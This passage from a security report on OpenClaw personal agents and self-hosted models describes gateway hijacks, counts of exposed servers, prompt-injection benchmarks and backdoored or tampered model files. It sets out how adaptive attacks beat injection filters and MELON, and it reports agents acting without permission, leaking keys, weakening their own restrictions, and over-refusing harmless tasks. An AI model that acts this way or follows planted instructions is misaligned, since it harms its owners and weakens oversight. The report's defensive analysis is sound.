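The gateway now checks for proxy headers. If they come from a proxy that the owner hasn't listed in the settings, the gateway doesn't treat the connection as local, and it rejects requests that need a login. Once the owner lists the proxy, the gateway takes the visitor's address from the header.

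Once the proxy is listed, the gateway's security also depends on how the proxy is configured. A visitor can send a header with a forged address, so the proxy has to overwrite the visitor's header. If the proxy only adds to it, the forged address may survive. When the proxy also handles logins, a firewall has to block every other route to the gateway, or an attacker could bypass the proxy. Programs on the same machine can also forge the headers, so the gateway never uses them to approve a new node automatically.

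### Web pages that reach the local gateway

The owner's browser also runs on her machine, and it runs code from every website she visits. Browsers generally stop a page on one site from reading data on another, but they did not apply this protection to WebSockets, which OpenClaw's gateway uses to keep connections open so that both sides can send messages.

In February 2026, Oasis Security published an attack on the gateway that became known as ClawJacked. It worked as follows:

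1. The owner visits a malicious or hacked website while her gateway is running.
2. A script on the page opens a WebSocket to the gateway on her machine.
3. The script guesses the password, hundreds of times a second. The gateway limited failed logins from other machines, but it neither limited nor logged those from loopback.
4. After a correct guess, the script registers as a new device, which the gateway approves automatically because the connection is local.
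5. The attacker can now read settings and logs, give the agent orders and run commands on paired devices.

Oasis Security demonstrated the attack from start to finish, with no sign of it on the victim's screen. The OpenClaw team rated the flaw high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours.

Oasis Security says that any website could take over an agent this way, but the script still had to guess the password. At 500 guesses a second, it would try all 300,000 passwords on a list of common ones in ten minutes. Guessing a random token of 24 hexadecimal digits at that rate would take far longer than the age of the universe. The attack therefore threatened mainly owners who had chosen their own passwords. They may have been a minority, since most of the exposed gateways that Censys saw in January required a token, but gateways on home computers could have been set up differently.

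The gateway still approves direct local connections automatically. It now limits failed logins from each website and slows down failed logins by other local programs without locking them out. According to the documentation, this delay would not stop an attacker who can open many local connections at once, so a long random token is still the main protection.

A flaw published about three weeks earlier, CVE-2026-25253, gave attackers the token without any guessing. (CVE numbers identify publicly reported vulnerabilities.) The control page could read a gateway's address from the link that opened it, which helps people manage a gateway on another machine, but the page did not check the address.

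1. The owner has logged in to the control page before, so her browser has saved the token.
2. She clicks a link, or visits a malicious site, that opens her control page with the attacker's server as the gateway address.
3. The page connects to that server immediately and sends it the token.
4. The attacker uses the token on her real gateway, loosens the sandbox and tool restrictions, and runs commands on her machine.

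Listening only on loopback did not protect the local gateway, because the victim's browser acts as a bridge to it, according to the maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026). The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and dates the fix, version 2026.1.29, to 30 January. The owner now has to confirm a new gateway address before the page connects. By April, the page had also stopped using saved credentials for an address that came from a link. A 3 February assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recorded in GCVE (2026), lists demonstration code but no attacks on real victims.

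The same mistake appeared elsewhere in the program within weeks. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026), the tool that agents use to manage the gateway accepted a gateway address as an argument, so a tool call could make the machine connect to a server someone else chose. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this.

Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents* identifies ClawJacked as CVE-2026-25253, but they are separate flaws. Version 2026.1.29 fixed CVE-2026-25253, while ClawJacked remained open until version 2026.2.25. An owner who installed only the first update could have wrongly thought she was safe from ClawJacked.

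### How many gateways are exposed

Published counts of exposed gateways range from about 21,000 to more than 600,000. Censys and CyberDesserts used Censys's scans. SecurityScorecard runs its own scans, and its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a public dashboard that updates every 15 minutes. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* covers almost two weeks, and fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* describes a public list of gateways.

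| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages, found by their title | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Installations seen at any time in the period | Over 30,000 |
| About 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Internet addresses with an exposed control page | 28,663 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Exposed installations on its dashboard | Over 135,000 |
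| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Live installations on four ports, found by software fingerprint | 63,070 |
| 1 June | fanweixiao | Entries on a public list, method not stated | 605,904 |

Much of the early increase was real. Censys saw the number grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week as OpenClaw became popular. It searched for the page titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed pages that already used the new name. SecurityScorecard found over 40,000 installations in its first day of scanning, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reported the higher figure later that month. If the dashboard kept installations that had gone offline or changed address, it would overstate how many were exposed at one time.

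CyberDesserts' figure is the best documented because the company published its search. It looked for responses characteristic of OpenClaw on port 18789 and three nearby ports, and counted only hosts that Censys had scanned since 30 March. That search would miss gateways on other ports and many behind proxies. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% from SecurityScorecard's 135,000 as owners secured their machines. Some owners probably did, but comparing two companies' scans can't show how many.

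Even the same search engine can produce very different totals. Etay Maor of Cato Networks checked Censys during an interview at the RSAC 2026 security conference and got almost 500,000, up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times. Without his search terms, it is unclear what he counted. The list from June is the latest count, but it promotes a commercial hosting service and gives no method. The latest figure with a published method is 63,070.

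About half of those 63,070 were on servers rented from three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A rented server usually has a public address, whereas a home router normally blocks incoming connections unless its owner changes the settings. Such a scan is therefore less likely to find a personal agent running on a home computer.

All of these counts measure reachable gateways, meaning those that respond to connections from strangers. None of the counts shows how many of these gateways are also unauthenticated, meaning that they accept commands without a login. Censys says only that most of the gateways it found required a token.

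A gateway is exploitable if an attacker can use a flaw to take control of it. SiliconANGLE reports that SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 installations, or 63% of deployments, as open to remote code execution, which means an attacker could run commands on them. But 12,812 is only 45% of the 28,663 addresses, so the 63% must be of a smaller total. HEAL Security reports later figures of 15,200 out of 42,900, or 35.4%, and says 78% of exposed installations still ran versions with one of the older names.

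To exploit CVE-2026-25253 in an old version of OpenClaw, an attacker needs the owner's browser to open a malicious link or page, so sending a request to an exposed port is not enough. But WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, lists six other flaws, with a severity score of 9.3, that version 2026.1.29 fixed. Some exposed gateways may have been open to direct attack through those flaws. The government had received no reports of attacks on its own networks. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but this does not show that the intruders got in through OpenClaw.

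These counts exclude owners who keep the gateway on loopback, but both browser attacks worked against those owners. For the owner of the personal agent, installing the two updates mattered more than whether a scanner could find her machine.

### What users and developers report

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines OpenClaw's security problems through complaints from its users and developers. The researchers, from York University in Canada, collected over 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

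Two open-weight models read the posts and flagged any that might describe a security problem. The researchers reviewed the 1,218 posts that both models flagged and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the GitHub issues. Two people independently matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and a third settled disagreements. A report could contain several weaknesses, and the total was 521.

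| Class | Number | Share | Typical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Weak login, or an agent acting beyond its permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Chats, keys or files visible to the wrong people |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside content that steers the model or a tool |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | A skill or package that runs unsafe code |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Credentials in unprotected files |
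| Network | 22 | 4.2% | A service open to outside connections |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | An agent stuck in a costly loop |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | No record of what the agent did |

These reported weaknesses are unconfirmed, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit them. One user described an agent that sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another said their agent used about two million tokens in six hours, retrying a failed task while they slept. But other posts repeat news stories, such as one about more than 900 exposed gateways, so the shares partly reflect press coverage.

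The filter may also have missed many relevant posts. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant. But if 1% of the roughly 24,000 rejected posts were relevant, the filter would have missed about 240 reports, more than the 162 they kept. A sample of 200 would still contain no relevant posts about 13% of the time. They therefore describe their counts as lower bounds.

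Their main finding is that the same trust boundaries keep failing. A trust boundary is a point where something from a less trusted source reaches something with more authority. In OpenClaw, the agent can treat a stranger's email as an instruction, a skill can inherit the agent's permissions, and a tool can have far broader rights than the owner's request needs. In one example, which the researchers reconstructed with dummy keys, a user asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent reads the settings files and includes the keys from them in its answer.

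Akhond and colleagues argue that access, injection and execution problems, which make up 64% of the total, come from how agents work, and that standard security practice can address most of the rest. But 64% is too high an estimate of the share that patches cannot fix, because the access class includes exposed gateways and weak logins, familiar problems that OpenClaw has since reduced by changing its defaults.

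The researchers also extracted 543 pieces of advice from Reddit comments. The most common was to limit what the agent can access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the machine (17%). The researchers infer that users are making up for protections that should be built in. The developers have added some of these protections. After one GitHub issue, for example, they made the control page show pending actions and require approval for them. Of the 180 issues, 137 were closed when the researchers collected them, though developers can close an issue without fixing it.

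### What patches can and cannot fix

CVE-2026-25253, ClawJacked and the proxy problem were ordinary software bugs. In each case, the software misidentified who was connecting or sent a secret to the wrong place, and the developers could fix it whatever model the agent used. According to Claw Times, OpenClaw has no central way to update installations, so each administrator has to install the fixes.

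Prompt injection that leads to a shell command is a form of tool misuse, with no faulty line of code to correct. By default, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the machine without asking for approval. The maintainers say this is an intentional choice about user experience and not a vulnerability by itself. They also close reports of prompt injection unless the attacker gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox.

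This makes sense as a way to sort bug reports. The maintainers also tell owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and to limit who can talk to it and what it can do. But if an owner keeps the default, one successful injection can make the agent run any command with her permissions. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that such risks come with agents in general and that OpenClaw adds no new category of risk. That seems right, although other harnesses ask for approval more often.

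Patches can limit what a hijacked model can do. OSV's *OpenClaw*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the rules meant to stop the agent from changing its own settings. The rules did not cover settings for the sandbox, the gateway's login or MCP servers, among others. A hijacked model with access to the gateway management tool could therefore permanently weaken its own restrictions. Version 2026.4.20 extended the rules. According to OSV, the developers replaced the list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones in version 2026.4.23, so any setting they forget to list is now protected.

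This fix helps most when the agent's shell is also restricted, because an agent with an unrestricted shell could presumably edit the settings file directly. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change that file as a trusted operator.

OpenClaw's security policy offers no payment for reports of flaws because the project has no budget for it. Under the policy, the person responsible for security is Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester who had described to Krebs on Security what an intruder could do with an exposed installation. Steinberger warned early on that "most non-techies should not install this", according to Enterprise Security Tech.

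For owners who open a gateway to remote users anyway, OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* gives starting restrictions. They keep the gateway on loopback, require a long random token, run most sessions in a sandbox and block every shell command. With those settings, the personal agent could still exchange messages with its owner but could not use the shell to save the plumber's invoice.

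## Running the model on one's own hardware

Suppose the owner of the personal agent moves the model to a computer at home so that no company sees her prompts. The agent is now fully local, but a stranger's email still reaches the model, and a hijacked model can still send her files out through the browser.

### What the provider no longer does

*Silent Brothers*, a survey by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, lists protections in hosted services that self-hosted models usually lack: content filters, usage limits, monitoring for abuse and staff who respond to incidents. Many of these measures protect other people from the customer, for example by closing the account of someone who writes phishing emails. Others protect the customer. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5, safeguards around the model stopped the few attacks that had worked without them. A local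 model has only the safeguards its owner installs.

The owner also no longer gets automatic updates. A provider that learns of a new attack can adjust its filters or retrain its model, and its customers benefit without doing anything. Downloaded weights stay the same until the owner replaces them.

She also has to update the program that runs the model. A popular one is Ollama, free software that downloads open-weight models and makes them available to other programs. According to a guide by Borecraft, Ollama's developers fixed a vulnerability in February 2026 without marking the release as a security update. The flaw got a CVE number only in late April, so many users had no reason to update quickly. In May, Ollama's Windows updater still had two flaws with no published fix, which together let an attacker run code at every login.

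### What fits on a home computer

Home hardware limits the size of the model. Owners usually quantize the weights, compressing them to about four bits (half a byte) per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes about 4 gigabytes of memory and a 35-billion-parameter model about 18, plus space for the context. GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, would take about 370 gigabytes.

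*Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) ran models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters locally and used providers' services for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A gaming graphics card can do useful work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) ran compressed Qwen and Gemma models on a desktop with an Nvidia RTX 5090.

### Injection tests on small models

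In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested five models on six kinds of industrial paperwork, such as chemical safety summaries, inspection reports and customs forms. They either hid an instruction in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. The instruction was to ignore part of the task, leave something out, change a fact, break the required format or leak confidential information. A program then searched the output for text indicating that the model had obeyed.

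| Model | Mean success of injections |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |

The three small models date from 2023 and 2024, so comparing them with a 2026 Claude model mixes the effects of size and age. GPT-4o, also from 2024, is a fairer comparison, and injections worked on it more than half the time. It is also unclear which Claude model was tested, because the paper's list of models includes Claude 4.6 Sonnet but its results are for Sonnet 5.

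The models only wrote documents and had no tools. Half of the 3,000 trials put the instruction directly in the prompt, which an outsider usually can't do. These direct instructions succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for instructions hidden in a document. Searching for known text may also misjudge some outputs. Claude once ignored an instruction to change a price but quoted the false price in its warning, which a simple search could count as a successful attack.

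*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) also found a large gap between current models. It tested attacks on Qwen3.6-35B, a self-hosted open-weight model, and Anthropic's hosted Claude Haiku 5.5 as they worked through AgentDojo tasks, which include banking, travel and office work. The local model looked only moderately worse under the benchmark's fixed injection, which succeeded in 10.4% of 949 scenarios on Qwen and 4.1% of 97 scenarios on Haiku.

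The researchers then used automated attackers that could make dozens or hundreds of attempts per scenario. Depending on the attacker, at least one attempt succeeded in 24 to 84% of scenarios on Qwen, but in only 5 to 6% on Haiku. Some attackers had an advantage against Qwen because they had practised on it or used it to write their injections. But the most successful attacker had trained on other models. It succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios on Qwen within 41 attempts, and in only five of the 97 on Haiku within 100.

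These attackers knew the user's task and learned whether each attempt had worked. A stranger who emails a hosted agent rarely gets such feedback. If the agent runs on a local model, the stranger can download the same weights, build a similar agent and revise the email in private until it works. No provider monitors these tests, and the model on the owner's machine won't have changed in the meantime. The stranger still has to guess the owner's harness, tools and instructions.

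A model's size is a poor predictor of how well it resists prompt injection. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models terminal tasks with instructions planted in places such as files and program output. Attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 22.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and 26.3% on OpenAI's GPT-5. In the Llama and Gemma families the larger model resisted better, but Qwen2.5 32B did worse than the 14B version. Dziemian and colleagues similarly concluded from the Gray Swan competition that a model's capability is a poor predictor of its resistance.

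Some weak models resist attacks only because they miss the planted instructions or fail to carry them out. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted instructions succeeded 30.9% of the time on an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, partly because its limited context made it miss them. An owner can't rely on a model's weakness for protection. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks, yet attacks on it succeeded 29.9% of the time.

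### Separating the model from the harness

An owner who switches to a local model may keep the same harness and change only the model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with five Chinese products based on it, using 205 test cases. These were mostly harmful instructions, from listing network connections to deleting files. The success rate ranged from 16% on MaxClaw to 55% on QClaw, but the products also used different models. Three of the runs allow a cleaner comparison.

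| Harness | Model | Successful attacks out of 205 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 |

Changing the model added 10 successes, and changing the harness added 34. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites the study as evidence that agents are far riskier than the same models used alone. The study is weaker evidence about the risk from a stranger's email, because most of the instructions were not hidden in other content. Many of the successes were also everyday administrative commands, such as showing the machine's network addresses. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, so none of the three runs tested the kind of small model people use at home.

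With planted instructions, the model mattered much more than the agent software. In the DTap tests, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 66.2% of the time in OpenAI's own agent software and 65.0% in OpenClaw. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 9.5% in Anthropic's software and 12.5% in OpenClaw.

A harness can still stop particular attacks. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex CLI, using the same models, and only 22.4% worked again. Some of the rest would probably have failed on a second try in the original harness. Reflection's short policy about tool results had a similarly large effect on some open-weight models, though only against one fixed message. If the owner keeps OpenClaw as it is and switches from Claude to a weaker model, more injections will probably succeed.

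### Tampered model files

Someone who runs her own model also has to trust the files she downloads. An attacker can publish a modified copy of a popular model and attack its users in three ways.

The first risk comes from the model's file format. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save models, can contain commands that run when a program opens the file. An attacker can use these commands to take control of the computer before the model generates any text. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of them, so opening the file does not run code from it. Some models also come with their own Python programs, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. GGUF, the format Ollama uses, is meant to hold only data, but a bug in the program that reads it could still give an attacker access to the computer.

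An attacker can also alter the chat template, the rules for arranging messages and adding role markers before the text reaches the model. A GGUF file usually includes one. A malicious template could add a hidden instruction to every request, or only to requests that mention a bank. The weights would be genuine, and the harness's logs might contain nothing unusual, because the model server applies the template after the harness sends its request.

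The third way is to train a backdoor into the weights, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears and then does something harmful. If the personal agent used such a model, an email containing the phrase could trigger the harmful action without any visible instruction. Nobody can reliably find a backdoor by inspecting billions of weights, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the phrase.

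The owner can lower these risks by downloading from the developer's official account, choosing safetensors or GGUF over pickle, and refusing to run bundled code. She can compare the chat template with the developer's version and first open a new model in a sandbox without network access. She can check the file's hash against one the developer published. A matching hash shows that she has the developer's file, but not that the training was sound.

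This check is harder for compressed models. Volunteers often produce the small versions that fit on home computers, so the original developer may not have published a hash for them. An owner with enough disk space and memory can download the original weights and compress them herself.

### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its local interface has no login. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that if an owner opens this interface to the network to use the model from elsewhere, anyone who can reach it can list and run her models. They can also load, copy and create models. A similar change of settings exposes agent gateways.

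Attackers find these servers by scanning for open ports. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found over 25% of them on ports other than Ollama's default, so scanning only the default port misses many. The scanner may then send an easy question to confirm that a model is running, and the answer can also help identify the model. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes scanners that asked about 27,000 times how many states the United States has.

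A stranger can use the model for spam or phishing while the owner pays for the electricity. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) describes criminals who, according to Pillar Security, searched for open model servers, checked the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount. An attacker targeting a particular owner could presumably replace her model with a tampered one under the same name, which her agent would then use.

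SentinelLABS found that over 48% of exposed Ollama servers advertised tool calling, and rated those servers the most severe risk. But advertising tool calling only means that the model can write tool calls. A harness or another program has to run them, so a stranger who requests a shell command from Ollama alone gets only text back.

The danger is greater when an owner exposes the software that connects a model to tools. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) reports that the security company Intruder found over 90 exposed agent-building systems whose workflows a stranger could read and change.

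Published counts of exposed servers differ mainly in what they cover and over what period. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) cites a figure from the VPN company Mysterium, and Cornelißen cites one from Rapid7.

| Date | Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published January 2026 | SentinelLABS and Censys | Ollama servers seen at any time in 293 days | 175,108 |
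| Same survey | SentinelLABS and Censys | Persistent core that produced most of the activity | About 23,000 |
| September 2026 | Mysterium, in Paganini | Exposed AI services; 2% had a web login | 36,769 |
| 10 November 2026 | Rapid7, in Cornelißen | Open Ollama servers in one scan | 7,675 |

The largest number is therefore not a count of servers open at once. The survey saw 36% of them only once, and it could have counted a home computer more than once if its internet address changed. Rapid7 used a different method, so its lower figure doesn't prove that owners have closed their servers. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that exposure of AI tools in general grew by more than 60% in nine months.

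Rapid7 also found signs of outsiders on 4,209 (54.8%) of the 7,675 servers it examined. On 3,091 servers, it saw model names that looked like markers, some containing the server's own address. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address. This evidence comes from the servers' lists of models, so it suggests that outsiders had changed something on the servers but doesn't show what else they did.

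### The case for local models

The best reason to run a model locally is confidentiality. A provider that stores many customers' prompts is an attractive target, and one breach could expose all of those customers rather than a single household. Some organizations may not be allowed to send their data out. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested open-weight models on preparing data from long-running population studies. The models reproduced human-written scripts reasonably well without sending sensitive records to an outside service, but the researchers still recommend human review of the code.

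Fixed weights also have advantages. Providers can change a hosted commercial model's behaviour, price or terms of use, and an update may remove one weakness and introduce another. An owner who has tested a local agent against a set of attacks can rely on the results as long as she doesn't change the model, harness or tools.

Large open-weight models have become much more capable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) collects developers' own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on tasks done in a terminal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 89.1%, but the developers used different harnesses, so these scores don't show that DeepSeek's model is better. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the best models overall.

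Open-weight models vary widely in their resistance to injection. In *IterInject* (2026), an attacker that revised its injections succeeded 90.3% of the time against a DeepSeek model, 64.5% against Qwen, 44.8% against MiniMax and 33.1% against GLM. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 appeared more robust against agent hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

The security company F5 Labs rated GLM-5.2 less favourably. On its July 2026 index of resistance to injection and jailbreaks, the model scored 46.58, compared with 81.13 for the large Qwen3.5 model and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. The two organizations used different tests, so a buyer would do better to attack the model in her own harness than to rely on either ranking.

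A company or university may be able to afford the hardware for a model the size of GLM. The owner of the personal agent would probably have to use one closer in size to Qwen3.6-35B.

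## Model training, filters and designs that separate instructions from data

The personal agent may read email that contains an attacker's instructions, whichever model its owner chooses. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and the owner can add a filter that looks for them. Both make a hijack less likely, but a persistent attacker can often get past them. Some designs instead keep strangers' text away from the model that chooses which tools to use. This prevents some hijacks completely but also makes some useful tasks impossible.

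### Training

To teach a model the instruction hierarchy, a developer creates conversations in which two sources give conflicting instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to send out a file. The developer then rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source. The training also has to include outside text that the model should act on, such as setup notes for a program the user wants, or the model may learn to refuse too much.

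Claude Fable 5 may be an example of this drawback. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) counted refusals in 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo. They suspect the model recognized the tasks as a prompt-injection benchmark. If so, it might refuse less in ordinary use. The model also completed 69% of tasks in the ordinary set-up, which is hard to reconcile with the count unless it completed some tasks after first refusing or the refusals came from other runs.

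The source of the training attacks also matters. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), image-recognition models trained on a fixed collection of attacks soon failed against new ones. Developers got meaningful protection only when they kept searching for new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had searched for. OpenAI's training against its attacker model GPT-Red seems closer to this continued search than to training on a fixed collection.

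### Filters

A filter is usually a separate, often small, model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The harness can run each email or web page through it before adding the text to the context. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters of this type, trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks.

A filter can also check what the agent is about to do. MELON runs the model a second time with the owner's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the tool results. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text, so MELON blocks it.

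Filters cause false alarms because the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate request. "Please send the signed contract by Friday" is suspicious in an advertisement but not in a message from the owner's solicitor. When a filter wrongly blocks an email, the agent may be unable to finish its task. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, Protect AI's detector sometimes misclassified the secret that the attacker was trying to steal as an attack and removed it. This stopped the theft by accident, but the same error could remove a code that the owner needed.

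### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, two meant to stop jailbreaks and ten meant to stop prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually against a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose automated attack.

The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence. In their search method, one model proposed new wordings, another scored how close each came to working, and the best went into the next round. The search made up to 800 attempts per scenario. Against filters, it also received the filter's confidence score. For other defences, the researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that worked.

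The attacks exploited how each defence worked:

- **Prompt sandwiching** repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model doesn't forget it. The search presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could complete that request.
- **StruQ** trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. The attacking model imitated a system prompt and succeeded in every case tested.
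- **Protect AI's detector** looks for text that seems malicious. The search wrote a dull note about a company policy that required deleting a file after each calendar change.
- **MELON** assumes that an injection will also work during its second run. The search added a line telling any system that was only summarizing the text to ignore the instructions.

MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the adapted attack raised to 96%. Attack success rates against the two jailbreak defences were 98% and 100%. The table gives the results for the defences tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack rates cover 80 selected AgentDojo scenarios, and the last column includes only scenarios where the search succeeded.

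| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adapted attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
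| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially reduced usefulness, but PromptGuard reduced Gemini's by only two percentage points. Even the fixed attack succeeded almost as often with PromptGuard as with no defence.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and every challenge was beaten by at least one of them. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted.

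### Whether a filter raises the cost enough

Defenders of filters can reply that a filter doesn't have to stop every attack if it makes attacks require too many resources. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept that filters "raise the bar" because an attacker has to deceive two models, but they point out that filters guarantee nothing. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, so a high success rate alone doesn't refute the argument about resources.

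The number of attempts an attack needs is a better test. PIGuard raised the median from 13 to 46, and the true increase was larger because 29% of its scenarios were still unbroken when the search ended. The protection is real, but PIGuard also stopped Gemini from completing almost half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do. The other filters raised the median to between 20 and 30 attempts, which is little work for an automated attacker. Choosing a different model helped more than most of the filters. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence took a median of 58 attempts, and the search failed in a quarter of its scenarios.

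Even needing 46 attempts does little to stop an attacker who can practise privately on a similar agent with the same filter. It is a bigger obstacle if the attacker has to test each wording on the owner's real mailbox.

Some filters are also useful against attackers who don't adapt to them. PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack on Gemini, and many of the injections that researchers have found on public web pages are cruder than those attacks. Even so, having a filter is a poor reason to give an agent access to a bank account.

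### Planning before reading

Nasr and colleagues did not test designs in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside text. Most of their attacks would have failed against such a design, because the agent would already have chosen its actions when it read the injection.

Many of these designs build on the dual-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the owner's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. When the quarantined model finds, say, an address in an email, ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then have the software send a message to VAR1 without seeing the address.

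Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, which the model can't use either |
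| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about his own document |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside text only by name | Change the value stored under the name |
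| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads outside text | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

Map-reduce would suit an owner who wants all her invoices in one folder. A separate model would check each file and output only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could still end up in the folder, but instructions inside it could not make the agent upload the folder.

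These patterns work best for agents with a narrow job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. That doubt extends to personal agents, which are meant to do almost anything.

### CaMeL on the personal agent

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known attempt to protect a more general agent. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published it in 2025. It combines the dual-model pattern with labels that record where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's parts in detail.

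Suppose the owner writes, "Send the plumber my latest bank statement as proof of payment. His address is in his last email." The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of her mail. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
mail = search_mail("plumber")
address = quarantined_model("Find his email address", mail)
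statement = read_file("latest_statement.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=statement)
```

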